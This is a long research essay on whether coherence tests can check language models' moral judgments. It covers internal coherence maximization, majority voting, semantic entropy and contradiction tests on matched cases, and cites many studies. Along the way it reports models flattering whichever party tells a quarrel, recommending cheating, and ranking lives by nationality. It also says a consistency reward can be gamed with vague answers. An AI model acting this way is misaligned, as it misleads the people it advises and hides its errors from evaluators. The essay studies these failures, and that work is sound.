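Researchers in a slaveholding society could test the model trained only on that society's text against a benchmark labeled by its citizens. The items could include "It is wrong to help a slave escape" and "A good citizen returns a runaway to his owner." Labeling either claim true makes the same label easier to predict for the other, and the two claims don't contradict each other, so ICM would mark both as true with a high score. Most annotators would agree, since enslaved people would not be among them and the few abolitionists would be outvoted. If there were enough abolitionists to prevent a strong majority, the filter would remove the item. The researchers could then report 96 percent accuracy and conclude that their model had latent moral reasoning capacities.

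The best reply is that such a society's own beliefs contain the materials for criticizing it. Suppose its writers also accept these three claims:

- All men have a right to liberty.
- Slaves are men.
- Slaves have no right to liberty.

These claims can't all be true. Denying that slaves are men would conflict with much else in the same texts, such as laws that hold slaves responsible for crimes and sermons that promise them salvation. Denying that all men have a right to liberty would undermine the citizens' complaints against tyrants. Giving up the third claim might then require the fewest changes, just as giving up the false claim about Prague did. A person could thus come to support abolition through reflective equilibrium, a philosophical method that Qiu and colleagues treat as related to the search for coherent answers.

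ICM as Wen and colleagues built it would miss this contradiction, because its consistency check compares two labels at a time and any two of the three claims are compatible. A researcher could add a check on larger groups of claims, but would then need a way to choose which groups to check.

Wen and colleagues suggest that mutual predictability enforces subtle kinds of consistency that explicit rules don't capture. In this case it probably wouldn't help, because it depends on which beliefs occur together in the training text. If most writers asserted that all men have a right to liberty and also defended slavery, the model would have learned to treat slavery as an exception, and the first belief would not make the second hard to predict. Shrivastava and colleagues similarly warn that their simpler methods may fail where consistent and salient human beliefs are wrong.

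The reply is stronger if abolitionists wrote enough for the model to learn their outlook too. The search could then find either of two coherent sets of labels, and the abolitionists' set would not need an exception for slaves. The reply is also stronger where the defence of slavery relied on factual errors that other texts would contradict, such as the claim that enslaved people could not learn to read. Even then, the search could return the defenders' labels because far more writers had repeated their claims.

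Researchers could test this by training a model only on text from before a certain date, then using ICM to label a mixture of general principles, factual claims and particular cases, with a check for contradictions among three or more claims. The important items would be those on which most writers of the time held a view that almost everyone now rejects. If the labels on those items matched the later view, and labels from bootstrapping without that check did not, this would be evidence that coherence can expose a shared moral error.

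## Majority votes over repeated answers

A language model may answer the same question differently each time, because it usually picks each token at random according to the probabilities it has calculated. Self-consistency decoding uses this variation by sampling many answers to one question and keeping the most common. Internal coherence maximization (ICM) instead compares the labels of many different claims.

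Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They prompted a model to write out its reasoning before answering, sampled 40 responses to each question and returned the most common final answer, regardless of the reasoning behind it. With PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, this raised accuracy on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K from 56.5 percent to 74.4 percent. The lower figure comes from a single response in which the model always chose the most probable next token.

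One of these problems is about a woman who has 16 eggs, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. One chain might subtract 3 and then 4, while another adds 3 and 4 first, but both get $18. A chain that leaves out the baking gets $26, and one that leaves out the price gets 9. Because correct chains give the same answer while mistaken ones give different answers, the correct answer can get the most votes even if the model is usually wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a model that is right 30 percent of the time. If the other 70 percent is split equally among seven wrong answers, a vote over 100 samples almost always returns the right one.

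Mistaken chains can't scatter in this way when a question allows only two answers, as moral questions put to a model often do.

### How a leaning becomes a verdict

Suppose we ask a model whether a doctor may help a dying patient to end her life, and it answers "yes" in 60 percent of samples. The probability that at least three of five samples are "yes" is

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68.

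With 101 samples, the probability of a majority for "yes" is about 98 percent. The table shows how quickly voting hides a model's hesitation.

| How often one sample gives the favoured answer | Vote of 5 returns it | Vote of 101 returns it |
|---|---|---|
| 55 percent | 59 percent | 84 percent |
| 60 percent | 68 percent | 98 percent |
| 80 percent | 94 percent | over 99.9 percent |

These figures are the same whether or not the favoured answer is true. A majority vote over 101 answers raises the chance of a correct answer from 60 to 98 percent if "yes" is correct, but lowers it from 40 to 2 percent if "no" is correct. The samples are drawn independently, but they come from one model and share its errors, so they are not like independent witnesses.

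A model's average accuracy doesn't tell us whether voting will help, because it doesn't separate random errors, which voting removes, from systematic errors, which voting reinforces. Suppose a model answers 60 percent of a long list of yes-or-no questions correctly. If it has a 60 percent chance of being right on each question, voting can make it almost perfect. If it is always right on 60 percent of the questions and always wrong on the others, voting won't change its accuracy.

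Majority voting can make a correct answer less likely even on questions with an answer key. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that this happened when small models voted over 64 samples on most of the hard science problems tested. The study also tried to identify which problems to vote on from only a few samples, but neither the agreement among the samples nor the model's uncertainty about individual tokens worked.

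Voting on several related questions can even create a contradiction. Suppose three samples discuss whether a doctor acted permissibly, and each one reasons consistently:

| | Was the patient's consent valid? | Is valid consent enough? | Was the act permissible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sample 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Sample 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

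The majority answers are that the consent was valid and that valid consent is enough, but also that the act was not permissible. Legal theorists call this the doctrinal paradox, because it can also happen to a panel of judges. Voting only on the last column would hide this inconsistency and the fact that samples 2 and 3 reached "no" for incompatible reasons.

### Disagreement as a warning

Instead of returning the winner of a vote, a researcher can use the size of the disagreement to decide whether to trust the model at all. This is harder when answers are whole sentences, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" differ only in wording. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, dealt with this by grouping answers that imply each other. They drew ten answers to each question and measured how widely the answers spread across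 groups. In the simplest version, the measure is

−(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …),

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the groups' shares of the answers. It is 0 if all ten answers mean the same thing, 0.97 if they split six to four, and 3.32 if all ten differ.

Semantic entropy is meant to catch confabulations, which are wrong answers that depend on chance. For example, when asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes named the right protein variant and sometimes a different one. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.79 at identifying wrong answers, compared with 0.69 for a measure that ignored meaning.

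Comparing repeated answers can't identify errors that the model makes every time. "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that," Farquhar said in an announcement by the University of Oxford (2024). Such mistakes are common on hard questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 samples on graduate-level science questions with four options and competition mathematics. On the science questions, at least 80 percent of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77 percent of cases, and the majority was wrong in 48 percent of those cases. A few questions may have had faulty answer keys, and GPT-4.1 is well behind the models of late 2026. But the problem didn't simply shrink as models improved. GPT-4.1's answers agreed with each other more often than those of its smaller version, GPT-4.1 mini, but were no more accurate, and Ding found a similar pattern among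 three newer Claude models.

For moral claims, semantic entropy is probably most useful for checking the facts in an argument. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of little-known people, split them into single factual claims, and wrote questions that each claim would answer. They checked whether new answers to those questions agreed. The same method could be used on an argument for a higher minimum wage. If the model gave a different figure for the effect on poverty each time, it would probably be making the figure up, whatever we thought of the conclusion.

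### Ignorance, ambiguity or a dilemma

Disagreement about the moral conclusion itself is harder to interpret. Suppose a woman asks whether to tell her father that he is seriously ill, and half of the model's sampled answers are yes. The model may lack a relevant fact, such as whether patients who learn such news late tend to resent it. The question may be ambiguous, because she doesn't say whether her father has asked. Or it may be a real dilemma, in which honesty and kindness would conflict even if the model had all the facts.

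A researcher could try to separate these causes of disagreement by supplying the missing facts, then spelling out the situation, and checking whether the samples converge. If they still disagree, the case may be a dilemma, or the model may be bad at weighing the considerations. Existing methods help mainly with ambiguity. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) argues that we should measure ambiguity by comparing possible readings of a question, because variation in the answers also reflects the model's ignorance. It leaves out questions that have several valid answers even when fully specified, and a dilemma would be one of these.

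The model's activations may also help distinguish dilemmas from questions the model merely knows too little about. Reblitz-Richardson found that the direction representing a dilemma overlapped about 2.7 times as much with the directions for its two conflicting concerns as with those for unrelated pairs, and that both concerns contributed about equally. This pattern could help if it is absent when the model merely lacks knowledge. The evidence is thin so far, since about 88 percent of the dilemma direction lay outside the directions for the two concerns.

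Disagreement may also be a better sign of a hard question than of a false answer. In *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026), models spread probability over several answers when a text was ambiguous, but were often confident when they were wrong. For example, one small model confidently misclassified the word "bug" in a text about software. If the same is true of moral claims, semantic entropy would flag reasonable answers about euthanasia and miss prejudices that a model states confidently. A model trained on the texts of a slaveholding society might defend slavery in every sample, and its semantic entropy would be zero.

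### Twenty-eight models on clear and ambiguous cases

In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) asked 28 models the same moral questions repeatedly. They wrote 687 clear scenarios, such as whether a driver should stop for a pedestrian, and 680 ambiguous ones, such as whether to help a terminally ill mother end her life. Each scenario offered two actions. They presented every scenario in six forms, varying the template and the order of the actions, and sampled 5 answers per form from each model for clear scenarios and 10 for ambiguous ones.

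Scherrer and colleagues asked each question in several forms, which let them separate two causes of disagreement. A model is uncertain about the scenario if its answers vary within each form. It is reacting to the wording if it answers confidently within each form but differently between forms. Some of the smallest models looked equally unsure overall, but three small OpenAI models were mostly reacting to wording, while small models from Google and BigScience were uncertain in every form.

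Most models chose the commonsense action in clear scenarios and were uncertain in ambiguous ones, which suggests that disagreement among samples carries some information about how hard a moral question is. Scherrer and colleagues designed the ambiguous scenarios so that neither action was clearly better, but seven models, including GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, still had clear preferences in them, with an average split of about 80 to 20. At that split, a majority vote over five answers would return the preferred action 94 percent of the time.

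Models made some systematic errors in clear scenarios. In one, a card player can deal himself better cards from the bottom of the deck, and at least seven of the 28 models chose cheating with a probability of 75 percent or more. Voting would make those models recommend cheating almost every time. Perhaps they treated games as exempt from the usual rules about deception, but the annotators disagreed.

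All these models are now old, but newer ones also tend to settle on one answer. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), four models, including Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4o, answered each moral or subjective scenario six times and were generally consistent. The prompt forbade neutral answers, which may have hidden some uncertainty. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) points out that people often decline to choose between two patients when the considerations are closely balanced, so a model that always chooses can seem more confident than human decision-makers are.

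Making a model more decisive does not necessarily improve its judgment. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, trained a small Google model to write better moral arguments, using the model itself as the judge. On Scherrer and colleagues' ambiguous scenarios, the share of verdicts that changed with the order of the options fell from 14.3 to 6.6 percent. But the model's accuracy at identifying the morals of fables also fell slightly, from 56.5 to 53.4 percent.

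### Votes on legal and political questions

Almost no studies have directly tested whether voting makes a model's moral or political answers more accurate, partly because measuring accuracy requires an answer key. Political studies, including *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), mostly measure which positions models take and how much these shift with the prompt. In law, researchers have used voting on questions of fact. *Place Matters* (2025) kept the most common of ten answers to each legal query to reduce chance variation, not to test voting.

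The most informative legal study concerns questions on which judges disagreed. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) summarized 500 American appeals cases in which one judge had dissented, giving the facts and the best arguments for both sides. They then asked three models 20 times which side should win. Some answers varied even with settings meant to remove randomness.

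| Model | Questions with conflicting answers | Agreement with the court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 10.6 percent | 52.9 percent |
| GPT-4o | 43.0 percent | 53.9 percent |
| Gemini 1.5 | 50.4 percent | 46.4 percent |

Claude gave the same answer all 20 times on 447 of the 500 questions, so majority voting could have changed very few of its answers. It agreed with the court only slightly more often than a coin toss would have. The court's decision is weak evidence of the right answer, since one of the judges disagreed with it, but Claude's consistency didn't come from finding the answer that most of the judges gave.

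A legal expert also read pairs of answers in which a model had reached opposite conclusions, and found no unsound analysis. The model had weighed the arguments differently. In one case about commercial speech, the outcome depended on whether a restriction was "no more extensive than is necessary", and the models sometimes answered yes and sometimes no. This kind of disagreement seems to come more from a dilemma or a vague standard than from ignorance. Reporting that the samples split 12 to 8, with the main reason on each side, would help a judge more than reporting only the majority answer.

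### When different models agree

Polling several models might avoid a single model's systematic errors, and this works to some extent on questions with known answers. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that consensus among different models beat self-consistency on every mathematics and science benchmark that was not already nearly solved, in one comparison by 2.6 points on hard science questions. In competition mathematics, however, *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) found that letting another model override a weaker model's majority vote could improve the weaker model's answers, but did not establish that this was better than using the more accurate model alone.

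Polling several models helps less when they make the same mistakes, and they often do. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice benchmarks. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time on one collection of results and 60 percent on another, roughly twice the baseline rate or more. The errors of more accurate models were more alike. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical of human forecasters.

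Shared influences can also make models agree on contested questions. In Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's study, GPT-4o and Claude agreed with each other 79 percent of the time. Given how often each matched the court, independent answers would have agreed about half the time. Something other than the court's view was leading them to the same answers, perhaps similar training or a slant in the summaries. In *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025), all eight models, when pressed to decide, excused a man called Heinz for stealing a drug. Their unanimity is much weaker evidence than agreement among eight people who had thought about it separately, because the models had probably all read discussions of this famous case.

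None of these studies isolates shared training text as the cause, and Scherrer and colleagues' results suggest that later training matters too. On the ambiguous scenarios, GPT-4, two Claude models and Google's PaLM 2 had pairwise correlations of at least 0.75, but none of the four correlated above 0.28 with any model in a group of mostly open models. The open models had also learned from a great deal of human text, but their developers had fine-tuned them only on academic tasks. Scherrer and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences produced the agreement among the commercial models. If so, a vote among them would partly measure what several companies had rewarded.

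Giving some models more weight than others doesn't solve this. *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (2025) pools moral judgments from several models without assuming that the models are equally reliable. Adding a fake model that answered at random hardly affected the agreement among the others, so the method is robust to noise. But without an answer key, a method like this has to estimate reliability largely from agreement, so if three of four models had learned the same prejudice, the fourth would look unreliable.

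## Contradictions between answers to matched moral cases

Suppose a model is given a story in which Tom looks in his sister's diary because he fears she is in danger, and it answers that he did nothing wrong. A researcher then rewords the story, reverses the order of the possible answers, or makes the sister the narrator. If the model now answers that Tom acted wrongly, its two answers can't both be true. This test relies on the rule that morally similar cases deserve the same verdict, and it doesn't need an answer key. The researcher changes a detail that shouldn't matter and looks for disagreement, whereas majority voting repeats exactly the same question and discards the minority answers.

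### What a contradiction proves

Suppose a researcher asks a model about 100 matched pairs of cases, and its two answers contradict each other in 40 of the pairs. At most one answer in each of those pairs is true, so at least 40 of the 200 answers are false, and the model is at most 80 percent accurate. In general, if the answers contradict each other in a share c of the pairs, at least c/2 of all the answers are false, though the researcher can't tell which ones.

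The answers in each of the other 60 pairs agree, but they could both be wrong. If every question has a correct answer, the number of false answers could be anywhere from 40 to 160. Suppose the model is equally likely to be wrong on every question and its two errors in a pair are independent. With an error rate e, the answers would then contradict each other in a share 2e(1 − e) of the pairs. Setting this equal to 0.4 gives an error rate of either 28 or 72 percent. As with the unanimous witnesses, we can't tell from the rate of agreement whether the source is fairly good or fairly bad.

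The bound of 40 assumes that no answer belongs to more than one pair. If a researcher compares one story with ten rewordings, and the model answers only the original differently, there are ten contradictions but perhaps only one false answer.

Contradictions can also arise by chance. A model that says "wrong" 60 percent of the time, whatever the wording, will contradict itself in 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48 percent of pairs. At least one answer in each contradictory pair is still false, but the new wording didn't cause the change. A researcher can separate the effect of wording from chance by repeating some questions unchanged.

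### Decisions that nobody can mark

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) developed this approach in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* for models whose answers people cannot grade, because the model is better than any human or because nobody knows the answer yet. For example, a model that gives Argentina a 50 percent chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50 percent chance of surviving the group stage. If it doesn't, we know before the first match that at least one of the forecasts is wrong.

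They tested chess programs, forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and two kinds of legal decision. Repeating identical forecasting questions showed that chance explained less than 20 percent of the large discrepancies between forecasts for paraphrased questions.

In one legal task, a small text classifier trained on past cases predicted whether a government had violated the European Convention on Human Rights. Researchers reworded one fact in each of 500 cases and checked by hand that the meaning stayed the same. When they picked the fact at random, the classifier changed its decision only in cases where it had been close to undecided. When they picked the fact it gave the most weight, rewording reversed half of its findings of no violation but only 7 percent of its findings of a violation. The number of contradictions therefore depends heavily on how hard a tester looks for them, and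 a low rate on random rewordings is weak evidence that a model is consistent.

The other task was closer to a moral judgment. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, using real criminal records. For each suspect, they made ten altered records that were clearly better or worse than the original, for example by changing a misdemeanour to a felony. In 78 cases, or 5 percent, the model denied bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one. These answers conflict, since hardly anyone thinks an extra crime could make a suspect more suitable for release. But the model made 11 decisions about each suspect, about 17,000 in total, and the bound guarantees only that at least 78 of them were mistaken.

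Like the rest of the method, even this conclusion assumes that each case has one correct decision. Perhaps a judge may reasonably either grant or deny bail in a borderline case, so that neither decision would be mistaken on its own. Releasing the suspect with the worse record while holding the other would still be unfair, and the check would detect that unfairness without having found a false claim.

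Fluri and colleagues warn that passing simple checks doesn't make a model trustworthy. A program that denied bail to everybody would pass this one.

### Rewording moral questions

The largest test with reworded moral questions measured how similar a model's answers were instead of counting contradictions. In *SaGE*, Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues (2024) had a language model write five paraphrases of each of 10,000 moral questions from an existing collection. Eleven models answered the resulting 50,000 questions. For each answer, another prompt produced a "rule of thumb" that the answer seemed to follow, such as "you should give money to the poor". The researchers then converted the answers and the rules into vectors and scored how similar they were within each set of paraphrases.

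The best score on the answers was 0.681, for GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4 scored 0.641, and the smallest model 0.243. Two answers can lower the score without contradicting each other. For example, both might say that Tom did nothing wrong, one because he meant well and the other because his sister was in danger. The score's correlation with people's judgments of whether two answers meant the same thing was only 0.56, or 0.59 when Bonagiri and colleagues used the rules of thumb. We therefore can't conclude from a score of 0.681 that 32 percent of the answers contradicted one another, or calculate a minimum number of false answers.

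They also calculated the score on two benchmarks with answer keys and found no significant correlation between a model's consistency and its accuracy. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the most consistent of nine models was Falcon 7B, which was 34 percent accurate. Mistral 7B was less consistent but 57 percent accurate. Results from nine small and now very old models are limited evidence, but they fit the argument that agreement between a model's answers reveals little about whether those answers are true.

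*Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024) reports more favourable results. The study used 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics and compared a model's answers across paraphrases, across related questions on one topic, between multiple-choice and open-ended versions, and across translations into English, Chinese, German and Japanese. Models including Llama 3 and GPT-4o were relatively consistent on all four comparisons, but less so on controversial topics such as euthanasia than on uncontroversial ones such as Thanksgiving.

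Only some of these comparisons can reveal a contradiction. A paraphrase or good translation has the same meaning as the original question, so opposite answers contradict each other. Related questions can consistently have different answers, since someone can support euthanasia for patients who are about to die and oppose it for patients with depression. A measure of similarity within the topic would count this distinction as inconsistency. Controversial topics may involve more such distinctions, which could explain part of the difference in measured consistency between euthanasia and Thanksgiving.

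Moore and colleagues also found that base models were more consistent than fine-tuned ones, and equally consistent across topics. Fine-tuned models, like the 165 people who answered the same kinds of question, were more consistent about women's rights than about euthanasia. Something in fine-tuning therefore seems to make models' answers less stable on certain topics.

### No to both questions

In *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found that most of the models they tested leaned towards answering "no" to moral dilemmas, so reversing the question reversed their advice. The people in the study showed no such lean. The researchers compared models with and without fine-tuning and concluded that the bias probably came from fine-tuning the models as chatbots.

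Two such answers strictly conflict only if the questions are opposites, such as whether an act is wrong and whether it is permissible. Someone who is undecided can honestly answer "no" to both "Do you approve of her decision?" and "Do you oppose her decision?", though answering "yes" to both is harder to defend.

Huang (2026) investigated the causes of these reversals in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, using 20 dilemmas and ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that were at or near the frontier in mid-2026. A model's "no" might reflect rejection of the proposal, a bias towards the word "no", or a bias towards whichever option is listed last. Simply reversing the question can't separate these causes, so Huang varied them independently over 1.35 million trials. Each effect is scored from −1 to 1, where 0 means no effect.

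Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its reasoning mode off, had the largest apparent bias, 0.91 towards "no". About 0.70 of this was a preference for the word itself and 0.21 a preference for the last option. When Huang replaced the words with the letters A and B and varied what each letter stood for, the model showed no clear preference for rejecting proposals, so its contradictions came from the wording and order of the answer options rather than from conflicting moral views.

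Conversely, GPT-5.6-Luna with reasoning off had an apparent bias of only 0.08 and would have passed the usual test, but the version of the test with letters showed a bias of 0.42 towards affirming whatever the question proposed. So a model can answer reversed questions consistently and still have a strong bias that affects its moral verdicts.

Huang also let the models state their decisions freely and had a second model record them. These decisions had a median correlation of 0.87 with the ratings the models gave on numerical scales. This suggests that the models had fairly stable views that the yes-or-no format distorted. If two one-word answers contradict each other, one of them must still be false, but the contradiction is poor evidence that the model's underlying views conflict. Tests of those views should use several answer formats, including free text.

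### Acting and leaving things alone

Models may also prefer whichever choice means doing nothing. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song et al., 2026) tested this with pairs of stories in which inaction leads to opposite outcomes. In one pair, a deer is badly injured. In the first version, a friend is waiting for instructions, and the question is whether to have the friend kill it. In the second, the friend is about to kill it, and the question is whether to stop him. Somebody who thinks the deer should die will say yes and then no, and somebody who thinks it should live will say the reverse. Saying no both times means leaving the deer alive in the first version and letting the friend kill it in the second.

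The researchers rewrote Scherrer and colleagues' ambiguous scenarios in this form. They then had a language model play a utilitarian, a Kantian and supporters of three other moral theories. They kept the 218 scenarios in which at least one character consistently favoured one outcome and another consistently favoured the opposite.

| Model | No to both | Yes to both | Consistent about the outcome |
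|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55% | 1% | 44% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 30% | 5% | 66% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45% | 2% | 53% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 5% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11% | 5% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% | 23% | 71% |

Two Qwen models, which the table leaves out, answered no to both questions in 27 and 17 percent of pairs. In each family the larger model did so less often, and all eight models are much less capable than the best models of late 2026. The rates would also be lower on an ordinary sample of moral questions, since the eight models averaged about 30 percent on the selected scenarios and 17 percent on a random sample of all the rewritten ones.

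Answering "no" to both questions can be coherent, so these figures don't give a minimum number of false answers. Many people think causing a death is worse than allowing one. They might refuse to order the killing of the deer but see no duty to interfere when somebody else has decided on it. The friend's decision may even be a reason not to interfere. Lee and colleagues worry about a model that would let a scheduled operation go ahead but wouldn't arrange the same operation if nobody had scheduled it. Those answers may also be coherent, because a surgeon's decision to schedule an operation is some evidence that the patient needs it.

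A utilitarian who cares only about outcomes would have to call one of the two "no" answers wrong, while a Kantian might accept both, so a tester who counts the pair as an error takes a side in that dispute. Answering "yes" to both is more suspicious, since few moral theories recommend interfering whatever the outcome. By that standard, Gemini 2.0 Flash was the worst of the eight models, with the lowest rate of saying "no" to both.

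### Siding with whoever tells the story

People often ask models for advice about quarrels, usually describing them from their own side. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *ELEPHANT*, gave 11 models both sides of the same moral conflicts. In 48 percent of cases, a model told each party that they were not in the wrong.

"You did nothing wrong, Anna" and "you did nothing wrong, Ben" don't contradict each other. A couple can quarrel over a misunderstanding that is nobody's fault, and the Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly has a standard verdict for such cases. Anna's and Ben's accounts may also contain different facts, so an adviser who hears each account separately can reasonably reassure them both.

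The result is worrying because people had already judged one party in these conflicts to be at fault. By that judgment, a model that cleared both parties was wrong about one of them. But this conclusion depends on human labels as well as on the comparison, so the test can't find errors without an answer key. When readers disagree about who was at fault, we wouldn't know whether clearing both parties was flattery or the right answer.

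A slightly different question could reveal a true contradiction. The researcher could present the same facts twice, changing only who is speaking, and ask each time who is more to blame, allowing "equally" as an answer. If the model blames Ben more when Anna tells the story and Anna more when Ben tells it, at least one answer is false, regardless of the labels.

### When the logic creates the conflict

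Converting answers into logical formulas still leaves room for dispute about which ones conflict, because the results depend on the choice of rules and on how the answers are translated.

Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025), in *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested whether models could draw simple inferences about duties. One inference goes from "you are required to do it" to "you are allowed to do it", and another from "you are not allowed to do it" to "you are not required to do it". The two are logically equivalent, and both follow from the principle that no act is both obligatory and wrong. Given no worked examples, GPT-4o accepted the second inference every time but the first only 57 percent of the time.

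Some of these failures may not be real errors. In one item, the premise was that you must look after your health, and the conclusion was that you "can choose to" do so. GPT-4o rejected the inference because a duty isn't optional, and most English speakers would take "can choose to" to mean that something is optional. This was one of five phrases the benchmark used for permission, so it can't explain all the failures unless it appeared far more often than the others. When given one worked example of each kind of inference, GPT-4o accepted the first inference 82 percent of the time.

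In other cases the standard logic of duty is doubtful. It implies that if you must tell the truth, then you must tell the truth or lie. This sounds absurd, and Ozeki and colleagues counted a model as correct if it rejected the inference. A checker that applied this logic would count the rejection as a mistake.

Translation caused larger problems in *Incoherent by Design?* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2026), which reported contradictions in up to 78 percent of comparisons. The researchers wrote four scenarios and gave each one nine prompts, three each in the spirit of duty-based ethics (Kantian or similar), utilitarianism and virtue ethics. Three small models answered the prompts, and Gemini and human annotators translated the answers into formulas. The researchers then compared the three answers within each group of prompts.

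The 78 percent figure comes from one scenario and one school of ethics, where 7 of 9 comparisons produced a conflict. Over the whole study, the tables show 19 conflicts in 108 comparisons, or about 18 percent. Each answer appeared in two comparisons, so 4 false answers out of 9 could account for all 7 conflicts.

In that scenario, a woman with dementia keeps asking where her dead husband is, and her child tells her that he is at the shops. None of the seven conflicts is between an answer that approves of the lie and one that condemns it. Three of them involve Llama 3.1 8B. In one of its answers, the right choice depends on motivations and consequences. In another, it depends on weighing honesty against the need to protect the woman. A choice can depend on all these things at once, but the translation turned "depends on" into "is right if and only if", which produced several incompatible definitions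 of the right choice.

Two other conflicts came from GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. It wrote in two answers that strict duty-based ethics forbids the lie, and in a third that Kantian ethics can permit it when the listener can't understand the truth. This may be a real inconsistency about how to interpret Kant, but all three answers defended the lie or criticized insisting on the truth.

In a scenario about library funding, Llama called it "morally justifiable" to share money with smaller branches, and in another answer said that favouring busy branches could also be justifiable. The two answers are compatible, since a librarian may have more than one acceptable option. But the translation of the first answer turned "justifiable" into an obligation to share the money, which ruled out the other policy.

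The prompts were not neutral rewordings either. One suggested that lying to the mother breaks a universal duty, and another that telling her the truth puts a rule above her welfare. Each then asked, "Is this morally correct?", so "this" referred to lying in the first prompt and to telling the truth in the second.

At least one conflict in the study looks real. A hospital director must choose between funding palliative care for ten dying children and funding a screening clinic that would save fifty adults a year. In one answer, Llama wrote that funding the children's care disregards the value of human life. In another, it wrote that the same choice respects the children's dignity and worth, and criticized the clinic for reducing lives to statistics. Nokhiz and colleagues acknowledge that their translations can lose nuance. To count contradictions reliably, they would need to ask for a plain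 verdict on the same act each time and have someone read each pair of answers in ordinary English before recording a conflict.

### Consistent preferences that people reject

A model could pass all these tests and still have terrible values. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' preferences were consistent by asking them to choose between many pairs of outcomes and checking whether a single scale of value could explain the choices. A single scale explained the choices of larger models better. Larger models were also more decisive and less likely to have circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

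Some of the resulting preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and some models' choices ranked AI systems above some people. Greater coherence had not removed these preferences.

Critics object that the study forced models to choose even between outcomes they considered equally good. A model that values all lives equally still has to pick one group, and small wording effects may decide which. The researchers put each question in both orders and treated a model that always chose the first option as indifferent. This corrects for a preference for the first position, but not for associations between countries and words such as "poor" or "save". The researchers also inferred the exchange rates indirectly, from curves fitted to many choices involving different numbers of people, and the same model might well say that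 all lives are equal if asked directly. These are good reasons to doubt the exact figures and whether a model would act on them. They are weaker reasons to doubt the general finding that coherence grew with scale, though the models are now old.

Whatever we make of the figures, the preferences were consistent only by some standards. A ranking of lives by nationality can be transitive, but it fails a test that compares cases differing only in nationality. We count that as a failure because we already believe that nationality doesn't affect the value of a life. The researchers objected to the preferences for the same reason, not because the choices contradicted each other.

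A model trained on the texts of a slaveholding society would easily pass tests that vary only the wording, order or speaker. If a researcher changed only whether a runaway was enslaved or free, the model's verdict would change, and its explanation would treat that difference as morally relevant. The researcher would need a moral argument to show that it isn't.

### Repairing errors or hiding them

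Developers can train a model to contradict itself less by rewarding it when its answers to matched cases agree. This makes the model more accurate only if it changes the wrong answer.

If exactly one answer in each of the 40 contradictory pairs is true, then 40 of the 80 answers are false before training. After successful training, both answers in a pair are the same, so each pair contains either no false answers or two.

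| Pairs that settle on the true answer | False answers after training | Contradictions after training |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 20 | 0 |
| 20 | 40 | 0 |
| 10 | 60 | 0 |
| 0 | 80 | 0 |

If training resolves the contradictory pairs at random, the model makes as many errors as before, but the test can no longer detect any of them. If it resolves fewer than half of the pairs in favor of the true answer, the model makes more errors than before, even though its consistency score becomes perfect.

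Training is most likely to help with contradictions like those of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came from a preference for a word or a position on the page. It could bring the model's one-word answers into line with the view it states in free text. This would remove an arbitrary influence and improve accuracy if the model's free-text view is right more often than wrong. On contested questions, training may make the model consistently give whatever answer the training text or the raters favoured, which would make an occasional prejudice constant.

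A model can also become consistent by giving vague answers. "It depends on the circumstances" contradicts almost nothing, so a reward for avoiding contradictions would encourage a model to say this in response to every moral question, including those with a clear answer.

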